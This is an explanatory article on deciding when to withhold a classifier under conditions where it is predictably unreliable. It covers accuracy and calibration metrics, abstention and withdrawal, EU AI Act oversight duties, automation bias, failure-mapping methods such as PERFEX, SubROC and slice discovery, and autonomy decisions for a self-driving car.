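# Deciding when not to use a classifier: predicted unreliability and the people who act on it

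## What does it mean to withhold a classifier under some conditions?

A classifier is a model that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter sorts email into wanted and unwanted, and a diagnostic classifier may sort tumours into benign and malignant. Classifiers make mistakes, and the mistakes often cluster in particular circumstances or kinds of case, such as in the dark, at one hospital, or among cases with some unusual measurement. A condition is any such circumstance or kind of case that someone can describe. Withholding a classifier under a condition means not running it, or not showing its output, whenever the condition holds, while still using it everywhere else.

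The problem also arises outside machine learning. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed research on how people work with many kinds of automated systems, and pointed out that bad weather or poor maintenance can degrade a system until relying on it becomes a mistake. Researchers can now try to produce a reliability map, which is a prediction of how well a given classifier will perform under each condition. The map doesn't determine what anyone should do where the classifier performs poorly. That depends partly on the operators, the people who use the output or decide whether the classifier is in use.

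### Measuring how well a classifier does

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies the standard measures to ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Of the 894 women in the data, 434 had a malignant tumour. Women were classed as high-risk if ADNEX estimated a probability of 10% or more. Of the 578 high-risk women, 414 had a malignant tumour, as did 20 of the 316 low-risk women.

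| Measure | What it is | ADNEX |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all labels that were right | 710 of 894 (79%) |
| Recall, or sensitivity | share of malignant tumours with a high-risk label | 414 of 434 (95%) |
| Precision, or positive predictive value | share of high-risk labels that were right | 414 of 578 (72%) |
| Negative predictive value | share of low-risk labels that were right | 296 of 316 (94%) |

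The gap between recall and precision comes from the low threshold, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour.

Recall is conditional on the true state of the tumour, which nobody knows when the model runs. The predictive values are conditional on the model's output, which the doctor does have, and Van Calster and colleagues consider them more relevant in the clinic for that reason. They also depend on how common the disease is, so a classifier's alarms can become much less reliable at a new site even if its error rates on each class stay the same. About half of the women in these data had a malignant tumour. If only one in ten did at another clinic, and ADNEX missed malignant tumours and flagged benign ones at the same rates as before, only about 23% of its high-risk labels would be correct.

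Accuracy misleads in a different way when one class is rare. If 1% of tumours are malignant, a model that calls every woman low-risk is 99% accurate.

Many classifiers also attach a confidence to each output, a number between 0 and 1. Confidence calibration is how closely those numbers match the share of outputs that are correct. In the usual example, given by Pavlovic (2025) in *Understanding Model Calibration*, seven of ten outputs with a confidence of 0.7 should be correct, and the match should hold at every other confidence level too. Good calibration does not imply skill. If seven in ten pictures in a set show cats, a model that answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 for every picture is perfectly calibrated, even though it cannot tell which pictures show cats.

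### A classifier that is worse at night

Consider an invented example. A classifier labels images from a security camera as "person" or "no person", and a guard looks at the same images. By day, when 80% of the images come in, the classifier is right 95% of the time. At night, with the other 20%, it is right 70% of the time. Its overall accuracy is

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.90.

The classifier gets 100 of 1,000 images wrong, and 60 of those errors are among the 200 night images. Someone who knows only that it is 90% accurate cannot tell that its errors are concentrated at night. *PERFEX* (Walraven, Adhikari and Veenman, 2022), which presents a method for finding such conditions automatically, opens with a similar toy dataset, where an overall accuracy of 0.6 is the average of 0.4 and 0.8 on different parts of the data.

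The classifier's own confidence may not reveal its lower accuracy at night either. Suppose it reports 0.9 for every image and is right 90% of the time over day and night together. Its confidence calibration is then perfect overall, but its confidence is 20 percentage points too high at night and five points too low by day. Van Calster and colleagues consider it practically unachievable for calibration to hold for every combination of input values, though an analyst can check it separately within chosen groups.

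### Abstaining, withholding and withdrawing

People can easily confuse three decisions, because each leaves the guard looking at an image with no label.

Abstention means withholding the label for a single case. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace the idea back to 1970 and divide it into ambiguity rejection, for cases that could plausibly belong to more than one class, and novelty rejection, for cases unlike those in the training data. The thesis *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) formalises the mechanism. A gating function g computes a score for the input x, usually from the behaviour of the classifier f. If g(x, f) is at or below a threshold τ, the system returns the label f(x). If the score is higher, it returns a rejection symbol. Developers normally choose the threshold in advance, and the software applies it to each case using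 little beyond the input and the classifier's response to it. At the guard's post, the system might give no label for one blurred image and label the next one as usual.

Withholding a classifier under a condition means turning it off for every case under that condition. The operator, or a manager who writes the rule for a whole shift, bases this decision on a reliability map and, ideally, on some knowledge of how well people do the task unaided. If the classifier is withheld at night, it is off from dusk to dawn, even for images that look easy. For every 200 images, the guard loses 140 labels that would have been right along with 60 that would have been wrong.

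Withholding a classifier at night discards its good night labels along with the bad ones. Abstention will save more of the good ones if the confidence scores separate them from the bad. But an abstaining system typically relies on the classifier's own scores, which may be least reliable under the very conditions that cause the errors. In the example with a constant score of 0.9, any threshold that rejected the night labels would also reject the daytime ones. A rule about darkness avoids this problem because it needs only a clock or a light meter, not the scores.

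Withdrawal takes the classifier out of use for all cases. The organisation that runs the system usually makes this decision, based on the system's overall record of errors, complaints and incidents across all conditions. If a classifier is right 95% of the time by day but unreliable at night, withdrawing it would be odd unless nobody could reliably keep it off at night.

The European Union's AI Act gives some of these powers to different people. Under Article 14, in the European Commission's text of the Act, the people who oversee a high-risk system, one whose use could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use it. They must also be able to override an output, stop the system and understand its limitations. A reliability map would help them understand those limitations. Under Article 26 of the same text, the organisation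 that deploys the system must give this oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. The organisation itself must suspend use, and inform the provider and the authorities, when it has reason to think that the system presents a risk as the Act defines one. These duties start to apply in December 2027.

The phrase "any particular situation" can refer to one image or a whole night. An important difference between overriding an output and withholding the classifier is that a guard who overrides a label has already seen it.

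### Conditions known in advance and conditions known on arrival

Some conditions are known before any case comes in. An organisation knows what time the sun will set and which hospital is using the classifier, and a forecast gives it at least a few hours' notice of bad weather. It can plan for these conditions by switching the classifier off for the shift, telling the guard beforehand and perhaps adding a second guard.

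Other conditions can be checked only once a case arrives. One of the illustrative rules in Walraven and colleagues' paper covers cases where a feature called length lies between 10.77 and 12.39, for which accuracy is 0.68. Nobody can tell whether the rule applies until someone has measured the length. Withholding is still possible, but software has to check each case and suppress the output when the length falls in that range. This may look just like abstention to the operator, but the reason for it is a stated range that the operator could have read about beforehand. The software suppresses the output for every case in that range, whatever the classifier's confidence.

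Some descriptions of where a model fails can't help anyone decide when to switch it off, because they depend on the answer the model is meant to provide. For example, "the model does badly on malignant tumours" may be true and useful for comparing models, but a doctor would have to know already which tumours were malignant to act on it.

### Trust, reliance and automation bias

An operator who does receive the output has to decide how far to rely on it. Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the output, whatever one feels about it. Reliance depends on more than trust. An operator may trust a system but lack the time to engage it, and people with little confidence in their own ability are more inclined to leave the work to the machine.

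People can rely on automation too much, which Lee and See call misuse, or too little, which they call disuse. Both terms come from earlier work by Parasuraman and Riley. In one case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Disuse occurred in some paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

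Studies of AI advice tend to count these failures one case at a time. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, so appropriate reliance requires telling correct advice from incorrect. This is hard at night. A guard who follows all 200 night labels accepts 60 wrong ones, and a guard who overrules them all rejects 140 right ones. To tell which labels are wrong, the guard needs evidence beyond the fact that the classifier is poor in the dark, usually the image itself.

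Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do under the current conditions. It is not directly related to confidence calibration, which concerns the classifier's numbers and could be excellent even if the operator ignored them. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They also describe two properties that suit the night problem well. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability, and temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in capability between moments or situations. A guard whose trust in the classifier stays at 90% is right on average but overtrusts it every night and slightly distrusts it every day.

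In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) say that trust calibration is still the dominant way of framing AI-assisted decisions, but they think researchers have stretched it too far. Calibrating trust requires a clearly defined problem in which someone can establish whether the output was correct. Deciding whether an image contains a person meets that requirement, but many medical or legal decisions may not. Benk and Sokol also note that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, often by counting the times people follow the system, although the two are distinct. A guard might follow the system often because they trust it or because they are in a hurry.

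Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, describes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output without checking it. For example, the guard sends out a patrol because the label reads "person", though the picture shows a fox. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, as when the guard lets an intruder in plain view get past. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of automation bias with current AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, though its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

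Romeo and Conti report from earlier reviews that automation bias grows when, among other things, an output is hard to verify or the system is usually right. The guard would find a dark image harder to check than a bright one. If the same guard also worked the day shift, eight hours of nearly faultless labels would be poor preparation for the night shift.

### Map, warning or no output

Overall accuracy gives an operator very little help in deciding when to withhold a classifier. Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022), in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, note that a figure of 99% does not show whether the present case is the one in a hundred that the classifier gets wrong, or even whether it resembles the test cases. They say a system could also report its past performance on similar cases, such as "right seven times out of ten in cases like this one", which is roughly what a reliability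 map contains. Lee and See give designers similar advice: "Show how past performance depends on situations." They want designers to aim for appropriate trust, which may well mean less trust.

All of that advice assumes that the operator still receives the output. A guard with the map has to remember what it shows, notice that dusk has fallen, and then discount a label that is already on the screen. With a warning at dusk, the guard no longer has to remember or notice, but still has to discount the label, which automation bias makes hard. Switching the classifier off removes that step too, but it also removes the 140 correct labels. A second drawback emerges over time, because people learn what a system can do largely by watching it work, and a guard who never sees a night label will not find out if the classifier improves.

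Whether the guard should get the map, a warning or no output therefore depends on how well the guard labels night images alone and how the guard responds to a doubtful label, and no reliability map contains that information.

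## How can the conditions in which a classifier errs be found and described?

The simplest way to make a reliability map is to begin with a condition that someone already suspects of causing errors. The guard's employer could gather images whose correct labels it knows, sort them into day and night, and measure the classifier's accuracy on each group. The employer should use images held out of training, because classifiers usually do better on the examples they learned from.

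Torgo, Azevedo and Areosa (2021), in *Beyond Average Performance*, make charts of this kind for one feature (any recorded property of a case) at a time. They divide the feature's range into bins and plot how often each kind of error occurs in each bin. One chart covers a model that labels breast tumours as benign or malignant, plotted against a cell measurement with values from 1 to 10. Of the 675 cases, 426 have the value 1, and the model gets only four of them wrong. For values from 5 to 7, it gets 6 of 57 wrong. A doctor who looked only at accuracy would feel much safer at the value 1 than at 5 to 7, but three of the four errors at the value 1 are malignant tumours labelled benign, an error the model makes at no other value. Three cases are not much evidence, but they show that the regions a map marks as risky depend on which measure of error it uses.

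Someone still has to choose which features to chart, and a chart of one feature can't reveal a weakness that appears only when two conditions occur together. Several research groups have therefore automated the search for weaknesses.

### How PERFEX builds a map

Walraven and colleagues designed PERFEX, short for Performance Explainer, to search every recorded feature of a dataset. It needs a trained classifier, a table of held-out cases with their true labels, and a performance metric such as accuracy or recall. It uses only the classifier's outputs, so it works with any type of classifier. It produces a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that sorts every case into exactly one group, and reports the classifier's performance in each group. Developers can use the tree to see where they need more data or better features. Walraven and colleagues also want it to help users decide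 when not to use the classifier.

The algorithm builds the tree one split at a time:

1. Take one feature and one value v that occurs in the data. Put the cases at or below v on one side and the rest on the other. For a feature with categories instead of numbers, put the cases in one category on one side.
2. Compute the metric separately on the two sides, giving e′ and e″, and take the difference |e′ − e″|.
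3. Do this for every value of every feature. Keep the split with the largest difference, provided that both sides contain at least a minimum number of cases, and store the feature and the value that define it.
4. Repeat the whole procedure on each side until the tree reaches a set depth or no acceptable split remains.

Step 3 of the printed pseudocode stores the difference instead of the value, which must be a slip, since nobody could sort a new case using the difference. In their experiments, Walraven and colleagues required at least 100 cases per group, allowed six levels of questions, and rejected any split with a difference below 0.05.

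Their toy dataset has ten cases spread along a single feature z, and the classifier is right on six of them. Splitting the cases at z = 0 puts five on each side. The classifier is right on two of those below zero and four of those above, so its accuracies are 0.4 and 0.8, a difference of 0.4.

The minimum group size matters even in this small example. Without it, the algorithm could split off the single case at one end of the line. If the classifier got that case wrong, the accuracies would be 0 and 6/9, a difference of 0.67. If it got the case right, they would be 1 and 5/9, a difference of 0.44. Either difference is larger than the one produced by the split at zero, so PERFEX would report a group of one. With a minimum of five cases per side, the split at zero is the only one allowed.

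Walraven and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary decision tree could also find the conditions that affect a classifier's accuracy. An analyst could mark each case 1 if the classifier was right and 0 if it was wrong, then train a tree to predict the mark. This doesn't work for precision or calibration error, because they are properties of a group of cases and can't be assigned to a single case. PERFEX can handle these metrics because it computes them from the group of cases on each side of every candidate split.

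The two approaches also treat small groups differently. A tree that splits to reduce the variance of the marks gives each split a score of w′w″(e′ − e″)², where w′ and w″ are the shares of cases on the two sides and e′ and e″ are their mean marks. The split at zero scores 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.04. Cutting off one wrong case scores 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.67², which is also 0.04, because the weights penalise lopsided splits. PERFEX has no such weights, so only the minimum size prevents it from forming very small groups.

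### How many cases a group needs

Walraven and colleagues derive a minimum size from the uncertainty in a measured accuracy. If the classifier is right on u of the n cases in a group, the estimated accuracy is e′ = u/n, and an approximate confidence interval for the true accuracy is

e′ ± z√(e′(1 − e′)/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. (This z has nothing to do with the feature in the toy dataset.) The full width of the interval, D, is twice the part after the ± sign. The product e′(1 − e′) is never more than 0.25, the value it takes when the accuracy is one half. Substituting 0.25 gives the widest possible interval:

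D = 2z√(0.25/n) = z/√n, and so n = z²/D².

For an interval no wider than 0.1, or five percentage points either way, n = 1.96²/0.1² ≈ 384.

Their experiments used a much lower minimum. With 100 cases, the interval can be 0.196 wide, or almost ten percentage points either way. The rule about length in the previous section had an accuracy of 0.68 on 134 cases, which puts its true accuracy between about 0.60 and 0.76. Even that range understates the uncertainty in the map, because the formula assumes a group chosen in advance, while PERFEX selects groups for their large differences, some of which are due to chance.

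Other metrics need more cases. Precision for a class depends only on the cases the classifier gave that label, and recall only on the cases that truly belong to the class, so those are the cases to count towards each metric's minimum.

### What PERFEX found in practice

Walraven and colleagues tested PERFEX on five datasets with five standard types of classifier. They trained each classifier on half of the data, built the map from a quarter, and checked it on the last quarter. The error for each group is the difference between the classifier's accuracy on the two quarters, and the map's error is the unweighted average across groups.

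| Dataset | Accuracy of the five classifiers | Gap between best and worst group (points) | Mean error of the map (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 49.0–56.5% | 38.8–52.2 | 3.6–5.7 |
| Car evaluation | 87.5–95.2% | 9.3–33.9 | 1.1–3.8 |
| Contraceptive method choice | 44.3–53.4% | 22.7–30.3 | 4.3–9.5 |
| Occupancy detection | 81.9–94.5% | 19.7–78.2 | 2.0–3.9 |
| Gaussian blobs (synthetic) | 75.6–80.3% | 26.6–32.3 | 1.2–3.5 |

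The largest gap in accuracy between groups, 78.2 points, belongs to a support vector machine that predicts whether a room is occupied. (The paper's text assigns this gap to the contraceptive data, but the results table does not support that.) The classifier was 86.8% accurate overall, but its accuracy ranged from 20.6% in the worst group to 98.8% in the best. Because there are only two classes, reversing its labels in the worst group would have given 79% accuracy. Walraven and colleagues had made the task harder by removing every feature except carbon dioxide and temperature, because the classifiers were nearly perfect with the full set. A random forest trained on the same two features was at least 80.3% accurate in every group, so a description of where one classifier errs may not apply to another trained on the same data.

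The maps' mean errors ran from 1.1 to 9.5 points. The largest came from the contraceptive data, which has only 1,473 cases. A quarter of that is about 368, enough for three or four groups of roughly 100, and errors of several points are expected in groups of that size. Maps of accurate classifiers had smaller errors, which also follows from the formula, because the confidence interval at an accuracy of 0.95 is less than half as wide as at 0.5. All of these checks used data from the same source as the map. In a separate test, the error grew when the sources differed.

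A larger case study used 40,266 trips from a Dutch travel survey. A random forest predicted whether each traveller drove, rode as a car passenger, took public transport, cycled or walked, and it was right 91% of the time. Walraven and colleagues then looked for conditions in which it had low recall for public transport, where recall is the share of actual public transport trips that it recognised. One group contained 4,163 trips that would take more than 30 minutes and cost more than €0.74 by public transport, but about 30 minutes or less by bike. Recall in this group was 7%.

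A transport planner can check all three conditions without knowing how anyone travelled, so the rule is usable. However, the 7% is based only on the trips in the group that people actually made by public transport, and the rule includes only the group's total of 4,163 trips, not the number made by public transport. If nearly everyone in the group cycled, the classifier might still be good enough for counting cyclists, though useless for counting bus passengers.

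### Why explanations of single predictions can reassure wrongly

Many tools explain a classifier's predictions one at a time. SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods, estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular prediction. For instance, a doctor might learn that a patient's label depends mainly on age. This helps explain why the classifier produced the label, but it doesn't show whether such labels are usually right.

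An example in Walraven and colleagues' paper shows how explaining a classifier's predictions differs from describing when it errs. The classifier labels a point red if its x value is below 20 and blue otherwise. The researchers switched the true labels of some points with high y values, so that errors depended on y. PERFEX found an accuracy of 0.72 for the 100 points with y above 10.96, and 1.0 for the other 200. A faithful explanation of any prediction could mention only x, because the classifier uses nothing else, but a user would have to look at y to avoid the errors.

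They then tried SHAP and LIME on a random forest with an accuracy of 0.76. PERFEX found a band of values of one feature where accuracy was only 0.51, close to chance for two classes. From this band, they selected cases that the forest had labelled wrongly with a score of at least 0.8. For these cases, both SHAP and LIME tended to mark one feature as much more important than the other. A doctor who saw a high score and a clear reason might well have trusted the label, though no doctors took part in the experiment. The explanations may still have been correct, because the cases lay close to the boundary between the classes, where the boundary's local shape could make one feature matter more than the other. The experiment shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are, because the researchers selected only confident mistakes.

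### Searching combinations of conditions

PERFEX chooses one split at a time and never revises an earlier one, so it can miss a weakness that depends on a combination of conditions. Suppose the security classifier does badly at the north gate by day and at the south gate by night, and well otherwise, with equal numbers of images in all four groups. Splitting by gate shows no difference in accuracy, and neither does splitting by time of day. PERFEX would stop there, without trying the split by both gate and time of day that would reveal the weakness.

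*SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) searches every combination of up to four conditions, such as "female and living in a rural area", to list the groups where a classifier does worst. It judges the classifier mainly by its ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Because the number of combinations grows exponentially, the software calculates the worst result that any narrower version of a group could produce and skips those versions if even that result would not make the list. On the largest dataset, this cut one search from about 20 hours to 12 minutes.

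Without further constraints, the search tends to find tiny groups. On Adult, a dataset for predicting income, the five worst groups averaged 27 people, and their AUC was 0.92 below the overall value. None of the five passed a significance test on separate data. Siegl and colleagues then added weights to favour larger groups with balanced classes, and kept only groups that passed the test. The top five then averaged 6,492 people, but their AUC was only 0.06 below the overall value. An operator could rely on those groups being real, but might see little reason to switch off the classifier for such a small difference.

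They also planted a weakness by reversing the classifier's scores for 54 people who fitted a particular description. When the search used ROC AUC, the groups at the top of its list largely overlapped with the planted one. With two other performance measures, it failed to find the group. However, AUC summarises the ranking of cases over all possible thresholds, so it does not give operators the share of wrong labels at the threshold in use.

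Torgo and colleagues also search for rules, but they compare the whole mix of errors in a group with the mix in the full data. A neural network on the Adult data was right for 85.1% of people overall and for 72.6% of the 413 people with doctorates. Most of the difference came from mistaking low incomes for high ones, which the network did for 14.5% of people with doctorates and 4.8% of people overall. Other rules, from a small dataset of glass samples, cover only five or eight cases, far below PERFEX's minimum.

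All three methods give an operator a rule that software, or sometimes a person with a checklist, can apply to a new case. PERFEX puts every case in one group with one figure, so it is easy to use for switching the classifier on or off case by case. The groups that SubROC and Torgo and colleagues' method produce can overlap, and together they may leave most cases uncovered. Rules can also be harder to understand than they look. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) reports rules found by a search on language models, including one with a 95% error rate for questions with a long chain of reasoning steps, no flat format and no late target. It presents these rules as candidates, not confirmed findings, and warns that not every part of a long rule necessarily helps to explain the errors.

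### Images and text

A rule about length is possible because the table has a "length" column. Images have no such columns, and a rule about the brightness of one pixel would mean nothing to a guard. *PERFEX-I* (Eker, Adhikari and van Rooij, 2024) adapts PERFEX to images by using the classifier's last-layer activations, a long list of numbers it computes just before choosing a class. The method compresses this list, and the tree splits on the compressed numbers. Each new image falls into a group, and the group's past accuracy becomes the image's confidence score.

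Eker and colleagues tested the scores on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The error was 6.83 percentage points for one classifier's own scores and 8.84 for another's, and it fell to 1.71 and 1.44 with the new scores, which is about as good as existing methods for correcting confidence. But the conditions are no longer readable, because a split on a compressed activation has no everyday meaning. Someone has to look through the images in a group and guess what they have in common, which Eker and colleagues suggest doing to find patterns in the errors.

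Researchers call the automatic search for such groups slice discovery, where a slice is a subset of the data. According to *BehaviorBox* (2025), early methods often relied on metadata, which works only if someone has recorded the right categories. Many newer methods cluster the images instead. Domino (2022) uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for images with similar content. It groups images that have similar embeddings, the same true label and the same prediction, so that mistakes of one kind end up together.

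In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) extended Domino to chest X-rays, adding radiologists' reports and technical metadata to the images. They trained classifiers with known weaknesses and checked whether the method could find those weaknesses. One classifier was trained on very few side-view images of enlarged hearts. When the method used images alone, an average of 62% of the ten most typical members of the best cluster came from this group. With metadata alone, the share was 91%, which is unsurprising because the metadata record the angle of view. When the weakness came from wrong training labels, the share with metadata alone was only 36%, compared with 67% when all the errors were pooled without clustering.

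Liu and colleagues describe a cluster by finding terms that are more frequent in the records of its misclassified images than in those of correctly classified ones. For the side views, they found "lateral". For the classifier with wrong labels, they found "portable", which points only indirectly to the real condition, a frontal view, because portable machines take frontal images. An operator could act on either word if it appears in the metadata, but a word that appears only in the radiologist's report comes too late, because the radiologist normally writes the report after looking at the image.

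Another approach builds the vocabulary into the classifier. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses classifiers that first predict named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then choose a class from those concepts alone. The method collects the misclassified cases, identifies the concepts that most influenced the errors, and clusters the cases by their scores on those concepts. Each cluster comes with a short list of concept names. On bird photographs with two known weak groups, an average of 78% to 83% of the ten most typical images in the matching cluster belonged to the right group, compared with 62% to 72% for Domino. The method needs this kind of classifier and a complete, accurate set of concepts.

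It also leaves out the cases that the classifier got right, which is a problem for anyone deciding whether to withhold it. Land birds in front of water are a known weak group in the bird photographs, but Konforti and colleagues report that the classifier got about 80% of them right. An operator who saw only a cluster of failures might think the classifier got nearly all such pictures wrong. The operator also could not switch the classifier off just for land birds in front of water, because that would require already knowing the bird's class. The operator could use only the water background as the condition, and would need to know the classifier's accuracy for all birds in front of water to make the decision.

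Even when shown a cluster of similar images, people may misjudge where a model underperforms. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people several groups of images on which a model had failed to detect an object, and asked them to describe where the model underperformed. Some groups came from Domino or a similar method called PlaneSpot, and others were random samples of errors. The researchers then tested each description by finding new images that matched it and measuring the model's accuracy on them.

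Participants gave correct descriptions more often for the groups of images from Domino and PlaneSpot than for random groups. But a description that fitted most of the images in a group was not significantly more likely to be correct, and different people often described the same group differently. With 15 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest relationship. Still, an operator should treat a description like "stop signs in snow" as a guess until someone has measured the classifier's accuracy on new snowy images. If the description is wrong, a company could needlessly keep a model out of snowy regions.

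For text, a language model can propose the conditions. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, build a tree much as PERFEX does, but describe each split in plain language, for example by the topic of a test question or the kind of reasoning it requires. A language model reads the test questions and their reference answers and suggests several ways of grouping them, without access to the tested models' scores. A second step assigns every question to a group. The software then uses the scores to choose between the suggested groupings. If there is only one tested model, it chooses the grouping that most reduces variance, with a penalty for very uneven groups.

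They tested this on five language models and four benchmarks, building each tree from 1,500 questions and checking it on another 1,500. Ranked by score, the weak groups fell in a similar order on the new questions, with rank correlations between 0.70 and 1.00. The gap between the weak groups' score and the model's overall score varied widely, from 1.4 points in one case to 37.9 in another, where the weak groups scored about 52% and the model scored 89.5% overall.

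The rules are easy for a person to read, but applying them takes judgement. Software would have to assign each new question to a group before the model answers it, and could choose the wrong group. Chen and colleagues' method also gives the language model the reference answers while it writes the rules, so some rules may depend on information that nobody has when a new question arrives. An operator would need to discard those rules.

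### A score for one case

Other methods score the risk of failure in each case without describing in general where a classifier fails. *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"* (2026) describes one such method for a model that outlines cancers in scans. The researchers turn each scain into a set of concept scores and train a second model to predict from them whether the outline will fail. The result is a number between 0 and 1, along with a measure of how much each concept contributes to the prediction of failure. A hospital could hide outlines whose predicted risk is above a threshold, but that would be abstention, and staff would have no condition to learn about beforehand.

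van der Waa, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable confidence measures for decision support systems*, wanted a score that users could understand. Their simplest version finds the k past cases most similar to the current one and counts those for which the current advice would have been right. If there are a of these, and b for which it would have been wrong, the confidence is

C = (a − b)/k.

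C is 1 when all the similar cases support the advice, 0 when they are evenly divided, and −1 when they all contradict it. If eight out of ten similar cases support the advice, C is 0.6. More refined versions give closer cases more weight. The system can present the score as a sentence that gives the counts, similar to the "seven times out of ten in cases like this one" that Cancro and colleagues had in mind.

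PERFEX records how often the classifier was right in a group, while this score compares the classifier's current label with the true labels of similar cases. If the classifier had mislabelled all ten neighbours but now gave the label that would have been correct for them, the score would be 1, the maximum. On two benchmarks, heart disease and handwritten digits, the score predicted whether a label was correct about as well as the classifiers' own confidence did. The score depends heavily on how similarity is measured. Simple distance works for a few columns of numbers but may fail for images, and a neural network that measures similarity better is itself hard to understand.

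van der Waa and colleagues also interviewed operators who keep ships in position with the help of an autopilot and a system that warns them when to step in. The operators understood the score from past cases better than two standard confidence scores, and could more easily work out what it would be in a new situation. Asked which description they preferred, however, they chose the output of a neural network's final layer. They expected that anything able to estimate confidence in their line of work would have to be complicated, and some thought that counting similar cases was too simple to be accurate.

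In a survey about a self-driving car, 40 people recruited online rated past experience with the car's advice as more important than understanding how it calculated its confidence. They preferred an explanation with a general summary of past experience to one that also described a specific occasion when the advice was wrong. A reliability map mostly describes past failures, so its makers may have to include information that users would rather not see.

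## Can failure be predicted before the classifier has run?

The maps in the previous section describe how a classifier performed on past cases. To withhold it in time, an operator also has to know that a bad condition is coming. The notice needed depends on who or what takes over. Software can hide a label in a fraction of a second, but a driver needs longer to take control.

In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) compare two imaginary self-driving systems. System A detects every pedestrian by day but is known to fail often at night. System B does better overall, but its failures are random. They consider System A safer because a person can take over at night, whereas nobody knows when to take over from System B.

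### A performance record for every place

An early attempt to predict failures in this way used a map. In *Learn from experience* (2017), Gurău, Rao and colleagues at Oxford worked with a car that drove the same route repeatedly. Its pedestrian detector is a classifier that runs many times per camera image, labelling each region as a person or not. The researchers assumed that the detector would do about as well at a place as it had there before under similar conditions. One bike rack on the route, for example, always produced false detections.

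For every place, the software counts successes and failures. A correctly detected pedestrian is a success, and a missed pedestrian or a false alarm is a failure. The aim is to estimate θ, the detector's success rate at that place. A simple percentage would treat 7 successes in 10 the same as 70 in 100, so the record keeps a beta distribution instead, which shows how plausible each value of θ is. Its density is proportional to

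θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1).

A new place starts with α = β = 1, which makes every success rate equally plausible. After k successes in n observations, α becomes 1 + k and β becomes 1 + n − k. With 7 successes in 10, the record is a beta distribution with α = 8 and β = 4.

To turn the record into a decision, the designers choose a threshold τ, the lowest success rate they will accept. The failure probability p is the probability that θ is at or below τ. The car can offer autonomy or deny it, which means asking the human to drive. If L_offer is the loss from wrongly offering and L_deny the loss from wrongly denying, the expected losses are p × L_offer for offering and (1 − p) × L_deny for denying. Denying is better when

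p > L_deny / (L_deny + L_offer).

Suppose τ is 0.6. For the place with 7 successes in 10, p is about 0.30. If a wrong offer and a wrong denial carry equal losses, the car denies autonomy only when p exceeds 0.5, so here it offers autonomy. If the loss from a wrong offer is three times as large, the cut-off falls to 0.25 and the car denies autonomy. With 70 successes in 100, p is about 0.02, and the car offers autonomy with either cut-off. At a place with no observations, p is 0.6, and the car denies autonomy with either cut-off.

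The formula treats each observation as independent given θ, but successive images often show the same pedestrian, so a record can look more certain than it should. A street with no pedestrians and no false alarms adds no counts. The rule also assumes that the human who takes over drives reliably.

### Sixty kilometres in Milton Keynes

Gurău and colleagues tested the records on 60 km of driving in Milton Keynes, England. The car covered the same route eight times over six months, in different conditions, and recorded about 70,000 images. They tested each drive using records from the other drives.

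Labelling every pedestrian by hand was impractical, so the researchers used detections from a laser scanner in place of hand labels. The laser is insensitive to the changes in light that affect a camera, and the car needs it only to build the records. On a set of images with 3,627 hand-labelled pedestrians, scores measured against the laser detections correlated strongly with scores measured against the hand labels, though the laser missed some people.

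They tried two ways of choosing which past observations to count. The location map uses everything recorded within a set distance, whatever the weather or light. It needs no live image, so the operator can have its predictions before setting out. The appearance map uses past images that match the live one in both location and appearance, so predictions for a night drive are based mainly on earlier night drives. These predictions can't be made until the live image is available.

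The table gives results for two pedestrian detectors, an older one based on a support vector machine and a newer neural network, with τ at 0.6. All figures are percentages of the whole route. In each cell, the first number is for equal losses and the second is for a loss three times as large for a wrong offer as for a wrong denial.

| Detector | Map | Driven autonomously | Wrongly offered | Wrongly denied |
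|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | Location | 6.6 / 2.1 | 1.4 / 0.5 | 51.4 / 55.0 |
| Older | Appearance | 41.3 / 24.1 | 12.4 / 6.2 | 27.7 / 38.7 |
| Newer | Location | 16.6 / 7.2 | 6.9 / 2.5 | 39.7 / 44.7 |
| Newer | Appearance | 32.7 / 18.2 | 14.1 / 7.4 | 30.7 / 38.6 |

(The paper prints 6.57% twice for the older detector's location map, but the error figures beside it imply about 2.1% for the second.)

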